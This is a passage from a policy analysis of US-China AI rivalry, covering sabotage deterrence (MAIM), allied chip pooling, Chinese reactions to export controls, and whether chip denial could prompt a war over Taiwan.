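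Michael Mazarr of RAND is the most thorough critic of MAIM among the writers here. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that its threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and in an earlier essay he and two colleagues foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

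These objections are strongest against bombing. A covert cyber attack on one training run needs neither hundreds of targets nor nuclear weapons. But as Mueller notes, the victim may not know who did it. That makes sabotage less risky for the attacker, but a threat that nobody can trace does little to deter. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the race as a series of games in which mutual sabotage can be a stable outcome, while the option of striking first adds instability.

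Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would offer either side hegemony. He proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each keeps up in research, improves its intelligence about the other and protects its own systems. Much of his argument depends on his forecast of gradual progress, because on Fearon's logic a gradual shift in power is far less dangerous than a sudden one. If progress turned out to be sudden, the rivals could put little trust in each other's promises. Mazarr concedes that a single, obvious threshold could change both sides' calculations.

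Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a plan that relies less on a forecast. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever path AGI takes, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing counters to an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. They don't aim to win or slow the race. In terms of Burdette and Demelash's variables, a resilient industry makes an attack less effective, and good countermeasures reduce the expected shift in power. A country that believes it can live with a rival's AGI has less reason to attack before the rival gets it.

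Hiding and dispersing AI facilities, as Mazarr recommends for resilience, would make them harder to attack but leave a rival less certain about what they contain. Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency because of that uncertainty. A country with a hardened AI industry and a large lead might also frighten its rival more than one whose lead looked fragile. The Rideout approach is therefore safest when both sides adopt it.

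### What pooling among allies does to the shift

Whether pooling chips and models among allies makes preventive war more likely depends on when it adds to their strength. We can compare three coalitions using the earlier worked case, in which war costs the declining state 2.

| Coalition | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Rival's value of fighting now | Rival's value of the best peace | Rival's choice |
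|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies pool nothing | 0.40 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.15 | Accept peace |
| Allies pool technology | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4 | 2.8 | Attack |
| Allies pool technology and would fight now | 0.55 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 2.8 | Accept peace |

In this example, pooling technology alone increases the rival's incentive to attack early, because it makes the coalition stronger later but not now. The rival has less to gain from an early war if the allies would also fight immediately. To offset the incentive created by the extra 15 points of later strength, the coalition's present chance of winning must rise by at least 12 points.

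Pax Silica has no defence clause, so it resembles the middle row. But its effect may be small, because it has hardly changed the coalition's later strength if the Elcano Royal Institute is right that the declaration introduced no new chip policies. An ally that moves the coalition into the bottom row also accepts more risk of entanglement in wars that begin for other reasons.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't grasp the stakes, if it can keep the project secret, or if the rivals think they might win. A broad coalition makes the last two less likely, since a project spread over many countries is hard to hide and a larger combined lead leaves rivals less hope of winning. Katzke and Futerman cite Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust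 military superiority" through AI, and observe that China and Russia have clear reason to fear such a project.

Allies might also reduce the risk of preventive war. Fearon's commitment problem arises because nobody can enforce a rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength. Allies could partly enforce that promise if they controlled something the rising state needed. If the United States could not run its best models in a war without Dutch, Korean or Japanese cooperation, those governments could refuse to help it coerce China, much as allies restrained Washington in at least four of the disputes Beckley studied. Beijing would then have some reason to believe that the coalition would not use all its strength.

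That works only if pooling gives the allies real control. Supplying minerals and machines to an American-run industry gives them some leverage, but withholding those supplies would take effect slowly because chips already in American data centres would keep working. Keeping copies of the most capable models on the allies' own computers would spread power more widely, but would also give Chinese spies more places to steal the models from. Such theft might reassure Beijing by shortening the lead, though no government intends that.

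Sharing with allies also differs from Fearon's suggestion that a rising state might give up some of its new strength to avoid attack. His example was the older European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to let the rival buy chips, as Washington did with the H200, whatever its motive. Such sales reduce the shift in power, but they also weaken the coalition if war comes anyway.

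Pooling also changes the likely targets. A government that wanted to slow the coalition's AI without striking American soil could attack a data centre, port or factory in a smaller member, and might expect a weaker response. Taiwan's chip plants are the obvious example. Iran has already attacked American computing power on partners' territory, hitting Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

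## How Chinese officials and scholars see Western technology controls

In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because of what its leaders expect to lose by waiting. Chip denial could push China towards war in this way only if Chinese leaders expect it to leave them much weaker. Their forecasts are secret, but officials and scholars have discussed the controls in public. Officials describe them as part of an American campaign to stop China's rise. Most of the scholars accept that this is the aim, but they disagree about how much the controls hurt China and how long America's allies will go along with them.

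### The charge of containment

On 6 March 2023, five months after the first American controls on AI chips, Xi Jinping told delegates at the annual meeting of a political advisory body in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China". He said this had brought the country severe challenges (RTHK 2023, citing the official Xinhua news agency). In *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023) called the rebuke unusually blunt, because Xi had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public.

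The published sentence does not mention chips. By pointing to foreign pressure, it also spared the government some of the blame for the economy, which had grown by only 3% in 2022, well below the official target. Xi's concern with security also predates the controls. According to China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics, his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022 was the first in which he gave national security its own section. He delivered it nine days after Washington announced the chip rules, but the Party drafts such reports over many months. The controls probably confirmed a suspicion he already held.

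China's foreign and commerce ministries say the United States uses chip controls to hold China back. In January 2025, after the Biden administration issued a rule capping AI chip sales, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025).

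That May, the US Commerce Department gave China a new grievance by warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach American export law. Earlier rules had stopped China from buying chips, but this warning also threatened its chip sales. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called it an attempt at a "complete blockade", according to *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*, an issue of Bishop's newsletter Sinocism (2025). In July 2026 American officials threatened to punish Chinese companies for "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called this "a typical form of AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

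Chinese objections to Western technology controls are mostly about trade and development. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, went further in a September 2026 essay, summarised in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political and ideological security and its critical information infrastructure. In Party usage, "political security" means above all the Party's hold on power, so if Chinese leaders share his view, they have more at stake than lost growth.

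### Reactions to Pax Silica

Beijing's first response to Pax Silica was mild. When AFP asked about the new supply-chain pact, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said only that the parties should follow market principles and keep supply chains stable (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025*, 2025). AFP had described the pact as an agreement on rare earths without naming it, so the ministry may not yet have decided on its position.

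Taiwan's presence at the summit drew a much harsher reply twelve days later. Peng Qing'en, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, of selling off the island's best industries to win foreign backing for separatism. Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office* includes an English version of his answer.

The foreign ministry hardened its tone once Washington demanded exclusivity. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that urged 35 governments, including members of Pax Silica, to "choose deliberately" and warned that joining China's rival framework would probably shut them out of the American one (*China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides*, 2026). Lin Jian, another spokesman, replied that China firmly opposed "creating bloc confrontation on AI" and that all countries could choose their own partners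 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*, 2026). He criticised no Pax Silica member by name, which makes sense if Beijing hopes to win some of them over.

The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore and four other countries, citing the risk that the chips would reach China. In Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and complained that Washington was interfering in China's trade with other countries.

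### The five-year plan

China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. In the draft, the government promised "extraordinary measures" to make advances in fields such as chips and high-end equipment, and to raise national spending on research and development by at least 7% a year, according to The Star's *China to boost tech self-reliance in next five years* (2026). Growth of 7% a year would raise spending by about 40% over five years. The yearly target is about the same as in the previous plan, so the stronger language came without a faster planned rise in total spending, although the government could still move money towards chips.

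The US Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the plan's priority technologies as serving both civilian and military aims. Several researchers found the plan's text confident. Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had worried about falling too far behind the United States. Governments write such plans to sound confident, but China's remedy for foreign controls in this one is a long programme of investment.

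### What the scholars disagree about

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, has published some of the gloomiest analysis. In *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025), a CICIR team argued that Washington was building a "de-Sinicized" AI ecosystem by spreading American technology abroad while blocking the spread of China's. They predicted that controls would only tighten under President Trump. Seven months later he allowed sales of the H200 chip to China, so the forecast was wrong about an important product, though Washington has since tightened other rules.

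Other scholars also expect the pressure to last. *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (Sinification, 2026) summarised 36 Chinese articles, talks and discussions from around May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Jia Qingguo of Peking University thought the visit had steadied relations without changing Washington's goal of strategic competition. Di Dongsheng and Ji Xianbai of Renmin University described American technology firms, security agencies and venture capital as a single interest group that profits from conflict. If they are right, support for the controls will outlast any one president.

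Zhang Jian, a vice-president of CICIR, argued that the joint American and European front against China and Russia was weakening, which gave Beijing more room to manoeuvre. A month later the Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica. The declaration commits them to little, so this does not refute him, but Europe was evidently closer to Washington than he suggested. Da Wei and Zhou Wuhua of Tsinghua University want an order in which China and the United States are the two main powers and other countries can "hedge selectively" between them. On that view, China would lose by forcing allies to choose a side, because it gains from keeping the blocs loose.

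Some scholars think the controls may help Chinese industry, but only under certain conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, interviewed in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), cited the Chinese model Kimi K3 as evidence that the restrictions had not kept China from approaching the frontier. But she expected higher costs first, domestic substitutes later and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese firms duplicated one another's work or made inferior copies, she said, the pressure could entrench the gap. Zheng Yongnian of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, already sees some of that waste. According to Sinification's summary, he complains that local governments and private investors rush into chips and large models and then abandon them.

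Market figures partly support the idea that controls spur China's chip industry. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But their share can rise without any increase in Chinese production. If Chinese firms buy 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, and controls then cut the foreign supply to 20, the domestic share rises from 20% to 50% even though Chinese factories make no more chips and the country has far less computing power. The CSIS paper also attributes Chinese suppliers' gains to government pressure on buyers and the improving quality of Chinese chips, at least for older types.

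In *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay translated by Sinification, Di Dongsheng urged Beijing to respond to American competition by using subsidies, finance and diplomacy to get as many countries as possible to adopt cheap, open Chinese models. He compared this to Mao's strategy of winning the countryside before the cities. He also expected the American AI boom to collapse by 2030 and doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive, so he has little reason to fear a sudden and permanent American advantage.

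### Whether chips and Taiwan are one problem

The Taiwan Affairs Office treats chips and Taiwan as one political problem. In May 2025 its spokesman Chen Binhua attacked Lai's proposal for a "non-red" chip supply chain, which would exclude mainland China, as economic decoupling and submission to the United States, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams DPP's push for 'non-red supply chain' in semiconductor industry* (2025). Peng said that Lai's conduct over Pax Silica would intensify tensions in the strait. Both men objected to Taiwan's alignment with Washington, and neither argued that China needed Taiwan's factories or had to act before the United States pulled ahead in AI.

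Chinese scholars mostly discuss Taiwan separately from AI and chips. Six of the 36 summaries in the Sinification digest mention Taiwan and eight mention AI or chips, but none mentions both. The Taiwan specialists focus on Trump's unpredictability, American arms sales and Japan. Li Peng hopes repeated meetings with Xi will steady Trump. Wang Hailiang wants Beijing to use the next three years to move Washington towards informal neutrality over Taiwan. Zhao Minghao of Fudan fears that American legislators and officials who underestimate China's resolve will drag both countries into war.

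Jin Canrong of Renmin University comes closest to describing a closing window. He thinks that after 2028 Japan might revise its constitution, rearm fully and perhaps acquire nuclear weapons, and that this prospect shortens the time China has to resolve the Taiwan question. His concern is the military of an American ally, and the summary of his argument includes nothing about AI or whether China should use force. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, sees a narrowing window for China to shape global AI rules before others shut Chinese firms out. He recommends diplomacy with different American interest groups and independence in chips and core algorithms.

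Zhang Zhan, political commissar of the National University of Defense Technology, draws the most warlike conclusion about technology. Zhang wants China to turn advances in AI and other fields into deterrence and future fighting power while overcoming foreign containment. The plan is to build strength over years, and it does not call for war now.

### How far to trust these sources

How to interpret these sources depends largely on their intended readers. Cai's Fudan centre published her interview in English, and Beijing would like Americans to believe her warning that more pressure would backfire on Washington. Jia and Zhao wrote for China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website with many foreign readers. Zhang Zhan wrote for *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's central school, whose readers are officials. Articles for a domestic audience are less likely to be messages to Washington, but their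 authors may be trying to please their superiors or win funds for their field.

Because of censorship, no mainland scholar could safely publish an argument for giving up the claim to Taiwan, and one who knew of plans to use force would not publish them. The absence of articles about fighting over chips is therefore weak evidence that nobody in authority has considered it. Scholars still have some room to criticise domestic policy. In the same digest, Wang Mingyuan of the Beijing Reform and Development Society writes that Chinese universities chase quantity and that research suffers from padded papers and fraud. Criticism like his and Zheng's is useful because it goes against official confidence about self-reliance.

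Translation adds errors. The CICIR team used a water metaphor in which Washington opens the spring of American AI and cuts off the flow of China's. The Chinese word for opening a spring, *kaiyuan*, is also the ordinary term for "open source", which the English version uses, so a reader without Chinese could think the passage is about software licences. China Leadership Monitor's translation of Xi's 2023 sentence includes "containment" and "suppression" but omits "encirclement", the word that best fits a complaint about a coalition. The selection of texts also matters, because translators choose a few dozen pieces a month for foreign subscribers.

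China's actions are partial evidence of what its leaders believe. Yang (2026), an opinion article for an advocacy group critical of Beijing, reports that Chinese customs told brokers H200 chips could not enter the country almost as soon as Washington approved their export in January 2026. Officials had already told technology firms not to buy the chips unless absolutely necessary. If this account is accurate, the government turned away chips after condemning the United States for years for withholding them. It may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or gain a better bargaining position, and either motive suggests that its leaders thought they could wait.

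## Whether chip denial gives China a reason to act on Taiwan soon

Chinese officials and scholars seldom publicly connect chips with a war over Taiwan, but some American analysts fear that chip denial could lead to one. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, set out the case. The United States has a narrow lead in AI and owes much of it to Taiwanese-made chips that China cannot freely buy. If Chinese leaders came to think this lead was about to become permanent, they might attack Taiwan to cut off the American supply, and they would want to do so before TSMC had built enough factories elsewhere to replace those on the island.

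The argument has five premises, and it gives Chinese leaders a reason for war only if they believe all of them:

1. Advanced AI chips will decide which states are powerful.
2. Chip denial will keep China behind for a long time.
3. The gap will grow if China waits.
4. Force against Taiwan would close the gap, because China would capture the factories or because nobody could use them.
5. The gain would exceed the cost of the war.

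### How much Beijing thinks AI chips matter

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a technology that could decide the balance of power. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick find it much harder to tell what Xi Jinping and his colleagues think. They note that China has focused on applying AI, for instance in robots, and that some of its researchers are trying routes to advanced AI that do not rely on large language models. Beijing may be betting that talk of AGI is hype. A government with that view would still want better chips, but it would not go to war out of fear of a rival's lead of several months.

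According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US export controls on AI and semiconductors*, the value of the controls depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. In the slower case, China may learn to make its own advanced chips first, and the controls would have sped up that effort. Chip denial therefore gives Beijing a reason to act on Taiwan soon only if AI becomes decisive while China is still short of chips.

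### What China can buy

American policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and that the chips carried a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States.

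Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported in July that Washington had licensed more buyers but that deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure deserves some caution, because at around $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 90,000, so most of the Hong Kong stock cannot be in Nvidia's reported sales.

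The older controls on chip shipments did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres, so on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a leading laboratory uses to train a model.

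Congressional leaders want to go further, and by early December they had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None had yet become law. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips. The Match Act would have Washington negotiate with its allies over chipmaking machines and then impose controls on their companies.

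But China's shortage of American chips is partly its own choice, and the stock in Hong Kong is further evidence that its leaders think they can wait.

### What China can make, and how far behind its models are

Outsiders have only rough estimates of how many AI chips China makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, raised its total capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026. Most of that capacity makes older kinds of chip, so the increase is weak evidence of growth in AI chip production. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted in the article, says the remaining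 bottleneck is the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

Estimates of the gap in computing power between the United States and China differ widely. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) cites figures that give the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 15%, or about five to one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly sixteen to one. The gap in spending is smaller. A Chinese research team expected China to spend about $220 billion on AI in 2026, compared with $840 billion in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

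The gap between American and Chinese models is comparatively small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. Following helps because a laboratory can distil stronger models, adopt proven methods, and use smuggled American chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that tighter controls and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. On one index that combines many tests, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though the index's method had recently changed.

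Chinese state media are more optimistic. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. Both kinds of estimate can be right, because a few points on a test may represent months of work when all the leading models score near the top.

China depends on American laboratories for ideas and on foreign chips for some of its training, and Washington is now restricting both, though the evidence does not show that denial has left China hopelessly behind. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working version of the most advanced lithography machine before 2030. If that is right, China's chip shortage could last through the years in which some American companies expect AI to change fastest.

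### Whether Beijing expects the gap to grow

Chinese leaders would have reason to hurry only if they expected to be worse off later. China Daily's boast of a record low suggests they expect the opposite, though the newspaper is meant to encourage its readers. Analysts in Global Times are more candid and expect the gap to last for some time, but Xiang thinks China can match or beat the United States in making AI cheap and widely available. The public may be less sure. According to The Korea Times, *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, called in October for greater confidence in the country's AI after online claims that China was failing to use it productively.

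American statements could persuade Beijing that Washington will try to widen its AI lead indefinitely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's Amodei, who wants to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. If Americans cannot name a lead that would satisfy them, Chinese leaders cannot know what would end the controls.

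In Fearon's model, only a large, fast shift in power would give Beijing a reason to act on Taiwan soon. An intelligence explosion could cause such a shift if Chinese companies lacked the chips to keep up. Beijing has no such reason if it stays a steady six months behind in AI, or if it expects to overcome its chip shortage by the 2030s.

### What an invader would capture

TSMC's factories depend on foreign machines, materials and staff, which weakens the simplest version of the argument, that China would seize the factories and use them. ASML's most advanced machines, which print the circuits, rely on mirrors from the German company Zeiss and need constant servicing. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the machines remotely.

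The factories also use light-sensitive chemicals from Japan, many of which spoil within months, and engineers design the chips mostly with American software. Nvidia would not send new designs to a factory under Chinese control, and Korean companies would probably stop sending the memory that AI chips need. TSMC's engineers know how to adjust thousands of steps so that most of the chips work, and many would flee or refuse to help. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) therefore argues that fears that China could leap ahead by capturing the industry are overblown.

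China might still learn something from the machines, and any engineers who stayed could speed up its own programme. SMIC has already made fairly advanced chips with older foreign equipment. But these gains would take years, and a government that went to war because time was running out would need them much sooner.

### Whether destroying the factories would hurt the West more

China could also bomb the factories or blockade the island to keep the chips from the United States. This version of the argument is stronger because it does not require anyone to run the factories. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, even with TSMC's plants in Arizona.

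But an attack would cut off new chips while leaving existing ones running. If the United States received no more AI chips and Chinese production continued undisturbed, China would have to double its stock of computing power four times to catch up under the sixteen-to-one estimate, and a little more than twice under the five-to-one estimate. Even at one doubling a year, that would take between two and four years, during a war or its aftermath.

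A war would also disrupt Chinese production. China's chip plants use Japanese chemicals and foreign spare parts, and its economy depends on shipping that a war would interrupt. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about 10% of its output in the first year, including nearly 17% of China's and nearly 7% of the United States'. Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would probably hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, because American companies buy far more of the chips, but it would probably hurt China's economy more than America's.

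### What Beijing seems to intend

China has wanted Taiwan since long before anyone made advanced chips there. Peter Harris, a political scientist, made this point in 19FortyFive, where he denied that China wants the island for its chip industry. In a later book-length study, Jared McKinney of the US Air War College and Harris (2024) list four reasons why Beijing might stop putting off an invasion: the end of the silicon shield, a closing window, the fading of the "one China" formulas that let both sides live with the status quo, and the Party's problems of legitimacy at home.

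Officials often cite 2027 as the year of danger because Xi has told the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. William Burns, then director of the CIA, described this order in February 2023 but said it did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military concluded that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies assessed that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. These assessments are compatible because being able to invade also strengthens Beijing's threats.

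China's military also has problems, including corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. In January 2026 the defence ministry put Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, under investigation.

Some observers think Beijing pays more attention to Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028 than to any military date. President Lai could lose to a candidate who favours closer ties, which would give China a government it could bargain with without loss of life. An attack in 2027 would end that chance. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, November 10, 2026*, judges that Beijing is probably using Taiwanese politicians and parties to influence elections. That month Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a legislator accused of taking more than $5 million from Chinese agencies. A Lai victory would make peaceful methods look less promising, so the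 risk of an attack may be greater after the vote than before it.

Beijing is also lobbying Washington over Taiwan. After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's official news agency reported that Xi had urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Trump's reported statement was not new American policy, but it gives Xi some reason to keep talking.

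### The oil embargo of 1941

People who worry about chip denial often compare it with the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Officials applied the freeze so strictly that oil sales stopped. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in, and Japan lost most of its imported oil. Its leaders calculated that the navy would run short within about two years. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

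In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland explains such decisions by what he calls trade expectations. He argues that dependence on trade keeps a state peaceful as long as its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, the same dependence gives them a reason to fight, because peace will leave them poorer and weaker. In the terms of Fearon's model, a cut in future trade lowers the value of the best peace.

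| | Japan in 1941 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Most of its imported oil | Most of its legal supply of advanced AI chips |
| Speed of the effect | The fleet would run short within about two years | Installed chips keep working and the lag builds up slowly |
| Own production | Very little oil | AI chips that are weaker and scarcer |
| Gain from conquest | Oil fields that it could repair and run | Factories that stop without foreign supplies |
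| Main opponent | Had no nuclear weapons yet | Has nuclear weapons |

The comparison with Japan's 1941 oil crisis fails most clearly on whether conquest would secure the supply. Retreating troops wrecked many of the wells in Southeast Asia, yet by 1943 Japan was producing about three-quarters of the pre-war output there. Japan was also already fighting a long war in China, which it would have had to wind down without oil. Chinese leaders are not fighting a war that they would have to wind down without chips.

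Washington's present course does carry the risk that Copeland's theory describes. Until now Beijing could expect each American restriction to be negotiable, as the one on the H200 was. The bills before Congress would change that. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* predicts that they will create law "that a future president could not trade away over dinner". Members of Congress see this as the bills' merit, but it would also give China more reason to think it has lost access to the chips permanently. However, chips are a small part of China's trade with the West. China's leaders still expect to sell cars, machinery and electronics there, and a war would end those sales.

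### The silicon shield from both sides

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in 2000. It refers to the claims that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too. American policy now weakens both claims.

Export controls that stop China from buying the best Taiwanese chips reduce what it would lose by destroying the factories, although it still buys many ordinary chips from the island. An opinion article in Asia Times argues more broadly that conflict may become more likely as the two economies separate. Pham and Scholten think the controls also push China to replace every foreign link in the supply chain, and that once it has, it will expect to lose less from an attack.

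Moving chip production abroad reduces what the United States would lose if China attacked Taiwan. TSMC has plants in Arizona and one in Kumamoto, Japan. The Kumamoto plant makes older types of chip, but in February 2026 the company told the Japanese government that it planned to make much more advanced chips at a second plant. If these plants could replace Taiwan's, Washington would have one less reason to fight for the island. But China would also gain less by attacking, because American AI could carry on without Taiwan.

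The net effect of building chip plants outside Taiwan depends on China's motive. If Beijing might attack to slow American AI, the plants remove that motive once they can operate without Taiwan. If it wants Taiwan for political reasons, as Harris says, the plants don't change its motive, but they weaken America's motive to defend the island. Much more evidence supports the second view, which counts against treating the Arizona plants as a way to keep the peace. Still, Washington had reasons to defend Taiwan before the chips mattered, including its alliance with Japan.

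On either view, the risk is highest in the years before the new plants are ready. RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) accepts that moving production could "quite possibly" give China a short-term incentive to invade, but argues for moving early because the military balance is shifting in China's favour. Pham and Scholten support a TSMC plant in Arizona but oppose moving the whole supply chain to the United States, because a chain spread across several allies makes the factories useless to a conqueror.

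### What this means for allies that enforce the controls

The Netherlands and Japan have more influence over how long China stays behind than their size suggests, because they control exports of chipmaking machines. Washington can license or stop a chip sale within weeks, as it did with the H200. But a Chinese factory without ASML's best machines will be limited until Chinese engineers can build their own, which may take the rest of the decade. If a long gap is what might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan, the allies' controls on machines matter most.

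The same machines help protect Taiwan, since their makers can refuse to keep them running for an invader. The Netherlands and Japan could extend that threat to the foreign machines in China's own factories, but only while their companies still service them. A complete ban on servicing in peacetime would therefore remove the threat. The first version of the Match Act banned servicing restricted machines. According to Eastland, Congress softened the ban to let companies service them with American permission. That leaves the threat in place but moves control of it from The Hague and Tokyo to Washington.

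Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, asked whether the allies should also restrict older technology to prolong China's reliance on imports, and warned that this could be costly. The answer depends on whether China would become more cautious or only work harder to end that reliance. Pham and Scholten expect China to work harder to end it, and suggest narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. Such conditions would give Beijing a reason to expect trade to resume, which makes war less likely according to Copeland's theory. An ally could ask for them in return for its cooperation, though Washington has not said what China would have to do to get the controls lifted.

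Enforcing chip controls probably adds little by itself to the risk of an invasion, since Beijing's motives are mainly political and Taiwan's chip factories would be of little use to it. The Dutch joined the 1941 oil embargo against Japan and lost the East Indies within months, because Japan could take the oil by force. China could not get ASML's machines by attacking the Netherlands, so it has more reason to retaliate against the enforcing countries through trade.

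## Export-control enforcement and Chinese retaliation against smaller allies

China has punished American allies through trade since at least 2010, when it held up rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands. Washington can also use chip controls to punish an ally's companies for what they sell to China. A government that never promised to fight for Taiwan may therefore face punishment from one power for obeying the other.

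### How American law reaches foreign goods

American export law covers some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or were made with American technology. Under one rule, a machine built in another country needs a US licence if controlled American parts make up enough of its value, usually more than a quarter for goods going to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts can need a licence if its maker used American software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses both.

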